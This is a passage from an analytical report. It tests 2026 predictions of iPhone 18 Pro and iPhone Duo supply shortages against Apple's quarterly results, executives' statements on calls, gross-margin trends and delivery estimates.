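| 10% | $1.1 billion | 2.2 percentage points |
| 20% | $2.2 billion | 4.5 percentage points |

No one outside the company would be able to see a shortfall of 5%. A shortfall of 20%, the top of Kuo's range for the cut in Apple's chip orders, would be hard to reconcile with growth above the forecast unless something else made up for it.

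Supply may still have been bad in that quarter, even though Apple beat its forecast. Apple sold mostly older iPhones, because the new ones were unavailable for the first 82 of the quarter's 91 days, and the iPhone 17 had been selling very well. Apple had also made its forecast after warning of worse shortages, so the forecast presumably allowed for them. Beating it showed that supply was no worse than Apple had feared in July.

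Revenue also rises with prices. The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026) attributed the quarter's results to early demand for the iPhone 18 Pro and to higher prices. Michael Parekh cited a Wall Street Journal article that attributed much of Apple's growth to price increases. Apple doesn't publish how many phones it sells. If the average iPhone sold for 5% more than a year earlier, revenue growth of 17.5% would mean about 12% more phones.

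A sales record also doesn't show that everyone who wanted a phone got one. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive on 1 September, told investors that iPhone revenue had grown despite supply constraints, according to *苹果财报会实录* (刘, 2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the call. Apple therefore missed some iPhone sales in the quarter, though many could have been iPhone 17 sales in July and August.

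The prediction that Apple would meet initial demand was probably close to right. Apple sold a lot of phones at launch, and a shortfall of a fifth or more looks unlikely. This doesn't show whether the memory problem never existed or whether Apple's suppliers fixed it in August by rushing deliveries, as Culpan said they were trying to do.

### Delivery times and shop stock

Apple's results contain no figures for delivery times or shop stock, so they don't show whether Culpan's other two predictions about the iPhone 18 Pro came true.

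Long waits would not be strong evidence for a memory shortage either, because new Pro iPhones often have waits of several weeks after launch, even in years when memory was plentiful. A fair test would compare the iPhone 18 Pro with the iPhone 17 Pro in the same country, with the same storage, and the same number of days after orders opened. Even then, a longer wait would show only that the gap between supply and demand had grown, possibly because more people wanted the phone.

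Which models were delayed would be better evidence of the cause than how long the delays lasted. Every colour of the iPhone 18 Pro uses the same processor and, if the leaks are right, the same 12 gigabytes of memory. If Apple had too few packaged A20 Pros, it could use them in whichever colours sold best, and waits would tend to lengthen across the range. If one colour took five weeks and another took one, the likelier cause would be a problem supplying the case or a poor forecast of demand for each colour. Delays limited to the largest storage sizes would suggest a shortage of NAND flash.

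A delay across the whole range still wouldn't prove that the DRAM shortage caused it. Every iPhone 18 Pro also needs a new variable-aperture camera, and a shortage of that part would produce much the same pattern.

Shop stock is even harder to interpret because Apple decides how to divide phones between its own shops, its website, mobile operators and other retailers. A shop can run out because Apple sent the phones to online customers instead. A low count in one sales channel is therefore weak evidence of how many phones Apple had in total.

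### The assemblers' schedules

MacRumors' prediction of compressed schedules is the hardest to check from outside, because the launch would have looked the same if Foxconn and BYD had received processors two weeks late and added shifts to deliver the phones on time.

Extra labour and air freight cost too little to appear in Apple's accounts. If rushing had added $5 to the cost of each of ten million phones, the total would have been $50 million, or 0.04% of Apple's revenue for the quarter. *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Apple's gross margin was near the top of its forecast range, but a cost this small could not have changed that.

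It is therefore still unclear whether this prediction was correct. Daily delivery records from Foxconn or BYD would settle the question, and would also show whether processors or some other part arrived late.

### What executives said about supply in November

On the November call, Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, blamed continuing shortages on "less flexibility in the supply chain". According to the summary in *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026), he also said that the constraints were easing because TSMC's 2-nanometre lines, which make the A20 Pro and the M6 processor for Macs, had taken pressure off the older processes. Memory was still a problem, and Apple expected Macs and iPads to remain in short supply for most or all of the holiday quarter.

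This makes it more likely that Cook mainly meant 3-nanometre chips when he blamed "advanced nodes" in July, because Apple's move to 2-nanometre chips would have done little to relieve a shortage of 2-nanometre chips.

In the translated remarks, Ternus said he was delighted with the response to the iPhone 18 Pro, then discussed its camera, battery life and processor. He said Apple was working to get the iPhone Duo to customers as quickly as possible. As Snell reported it, Khan's warning about the holiday quarter concerned the Mac and iPad. The iPhone brought in half of Apple's revenue, so a serious iPhone 18 Pro shortage six weeks after launch would have been the most important one to warn about. Supply had probably caught up with demand by then, or come close.

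In the last week of October, Apple also announced an iPad mini that uses the A20 Pro. This is modest evidence against a lasting shortage of packaged A20 Pros, because Apple could have postponed the tablet if it had needed every chip for phones. But Apple would have chosen the chip long before August, and a tablet can use processors with a faulty graphics core that Apple wouldn't put in an iPhone.

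The memory shortage on the Mac and iPad may help explain why the iPhone did well. A Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory uses as much DRAM as two iPhone 18 Pros. If suppliers couldn't deliver everything Apple had ordered, Apple had good reason to ask them to make iPhone parts first. Suppliers could have assigned more DRAM dies to the A20 Pro, though they would have needed some notice because the chip takes memory in its own arrangement. Mac and iPad buyers would then have faced some of the delays that Culpan predicted for iPhone buyers.

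The September-quarter figures offer some support for this. iPad revenue fell by 10%, which Ternus blamed on supply constraints and a difficult comparison with the year before, according to Michael Parekh. But Mac revenue rose by 24% despite constraints, so Apple was clearly not withholding memory from every other product to protect the iPhone. Nobody at Apple has said publicly that it moved memory between products in this way.

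Kuo's June estimate of a cut in Apple's chip orders is harder to judge so far, because most of the period it covers falls after the September quarter. Apple forecast total revenue growth of 7% to 10% for the December quarter, down from 12% in the September quarter. A cut in iPhone shipments would fit that forecast, but so would slower growth in services and the absence of a new standard iPhone.

### Memory costs and the profit margin

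Apple forecast a gross margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, down from 47.9% (Reuters, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*). Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, named memory costs as the main reason (박, 2026, *애플, 영업익 10% 늘었지만…"메모리값 전례 없는 수준"*). The forecast also includes the cost of running Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, for more customers.

Tariff refunds make the fall in margin look more sudden than it is. They added about two percentage points to the margin in the June quarter and about one in the September quarter, and Apple expects none in the December quarter.

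| Quarter | Reported gross margin | Without tariff refunds |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| July to September 2026 | 47.9% | about 46.9% |
| October to December 2026 (forecast) | 45–46% | 45–46% |

Without the refunds, the margin fell by about 1.2 points in each of the last two reported quarters, and Apple expects it to fall another 0.9 to 1.9 points. Memory is pushing the margin down fairly steadily, but about one point of the drop in the headline figure is unrelated to memory.

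Ternus expected memory prices to keep rising after December. Apple's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing services grew by $33 billion during the September quarter, and Snell attributed the increase to the memory crisis. Some of the increase is probably seasonal, since Apple needs more parts and manufacturing before the holidays, and the total doesn't separate higher prices from larger orders.

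These figures confirm that Apple was paying much more for memory, but they don't show whether it was getting enough. A buyer paying three times the old price will report lower margins whether its chips arrive on time or late. Culpan and Kuo agreed that memory was scarce, so the lower margin is consistent with both of their accounts.

### The iPhone Duo

The iPhone Duo has been much harder to get. Apple began selling it on 23 October, according to Free Press Journal's *'iPhone Duo Units Are Constrained As Of Today'*, so none of its sales count towards the September-quarter results.

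The first batch sold out on 16 October, and delivery estimates in the United States moved to late January 2027. *Apple can't say when iPhone Duo supply constraints will ease* (Chawake, 2026) reported that the estimates were still late January on 3 November, so someone who ordered that day faced a wait of about 12 weeks. Ternus told Reuters that production was ramping up well but that he couldn't predict when supply would match demand. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Apple CEO says he's 'not able to predict'*, the shortage probably wouldn't end in 2026.

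The estimate stayed the same for more than two weeks even though Apple was still taking orders. Perhaps new orders had slowed, or Apple had raised its planned output enough to absorb them. Late January may also have been a cautious date that Apple gave everyone after the first batch. Without order numbers, the length of the wait is weak evidence of how many phones Apple was making.

Culpan's August report also covered the Duo, so his prediction of longer delivery times came true for one of the new iPhones. The phone itself may not have been late, though. He had listed it among phones due in less than six weeks, but he was probably counting to the announcement, since even the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale 44 days after his post. By that measure the Duo was on time, and Apple may always have planned the six weeks between its announcement and its release.

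Ternus didn't blame memory, the A20 Pro, the screen or the hinge in the remarks that Free Press Journal and すまほん!!'s *iPhone Duoの品薄、解消時期は「予測できない」とApple新CEO語る* (2026) reported. Apple blamed memory for Mac and iPad shortages the same day, so its silence here would be a little odd if memory were the cause. But companies like to present a shortage of a new product as a sign of its popularity, and Ternus didn't need to name a part.

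The production plan that Culpan reported is a better reason to doubt that processors or memory were holding up the Duo. It included far fewer foldables than Pro phones, which use the same processor. Moving 5% of the Pro models' processors to the Duo could have let Apple build another 4.5 to 5 million foldables, about a quarter of the Duo's planned lifetime production. Ternus called the Duo "the most transformational iPhone since the original", so Apple would presumably have done this if processors were all it lacked.

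The foldable screen and hinge are more likely bottlenecks because Apple had never mass-produced a phone with either. *iPhone Duo opens new growth path as AI, services, costs test Ternus* (Lee, 2026) mentioned supply constraints alongside reported problems with display quality. Some owners had complained of cracks in the inner screen. Ternus said customers had returned only a very small proportion of phones over the problem, and that Apple was replacing them.

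Those returns can't explain much of the shortage. If Apple had sold a million Duos and replaced 2% of them, it would have needed 20,000 extra phones. Screens that fail inspection at the factory could matter far more, but Apple hasn't published how many do, and the number can't be inferred from cracks that appear after weeks of folding. すまほん!! also cited a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that replacements were late because Apple had too few phones in stock.
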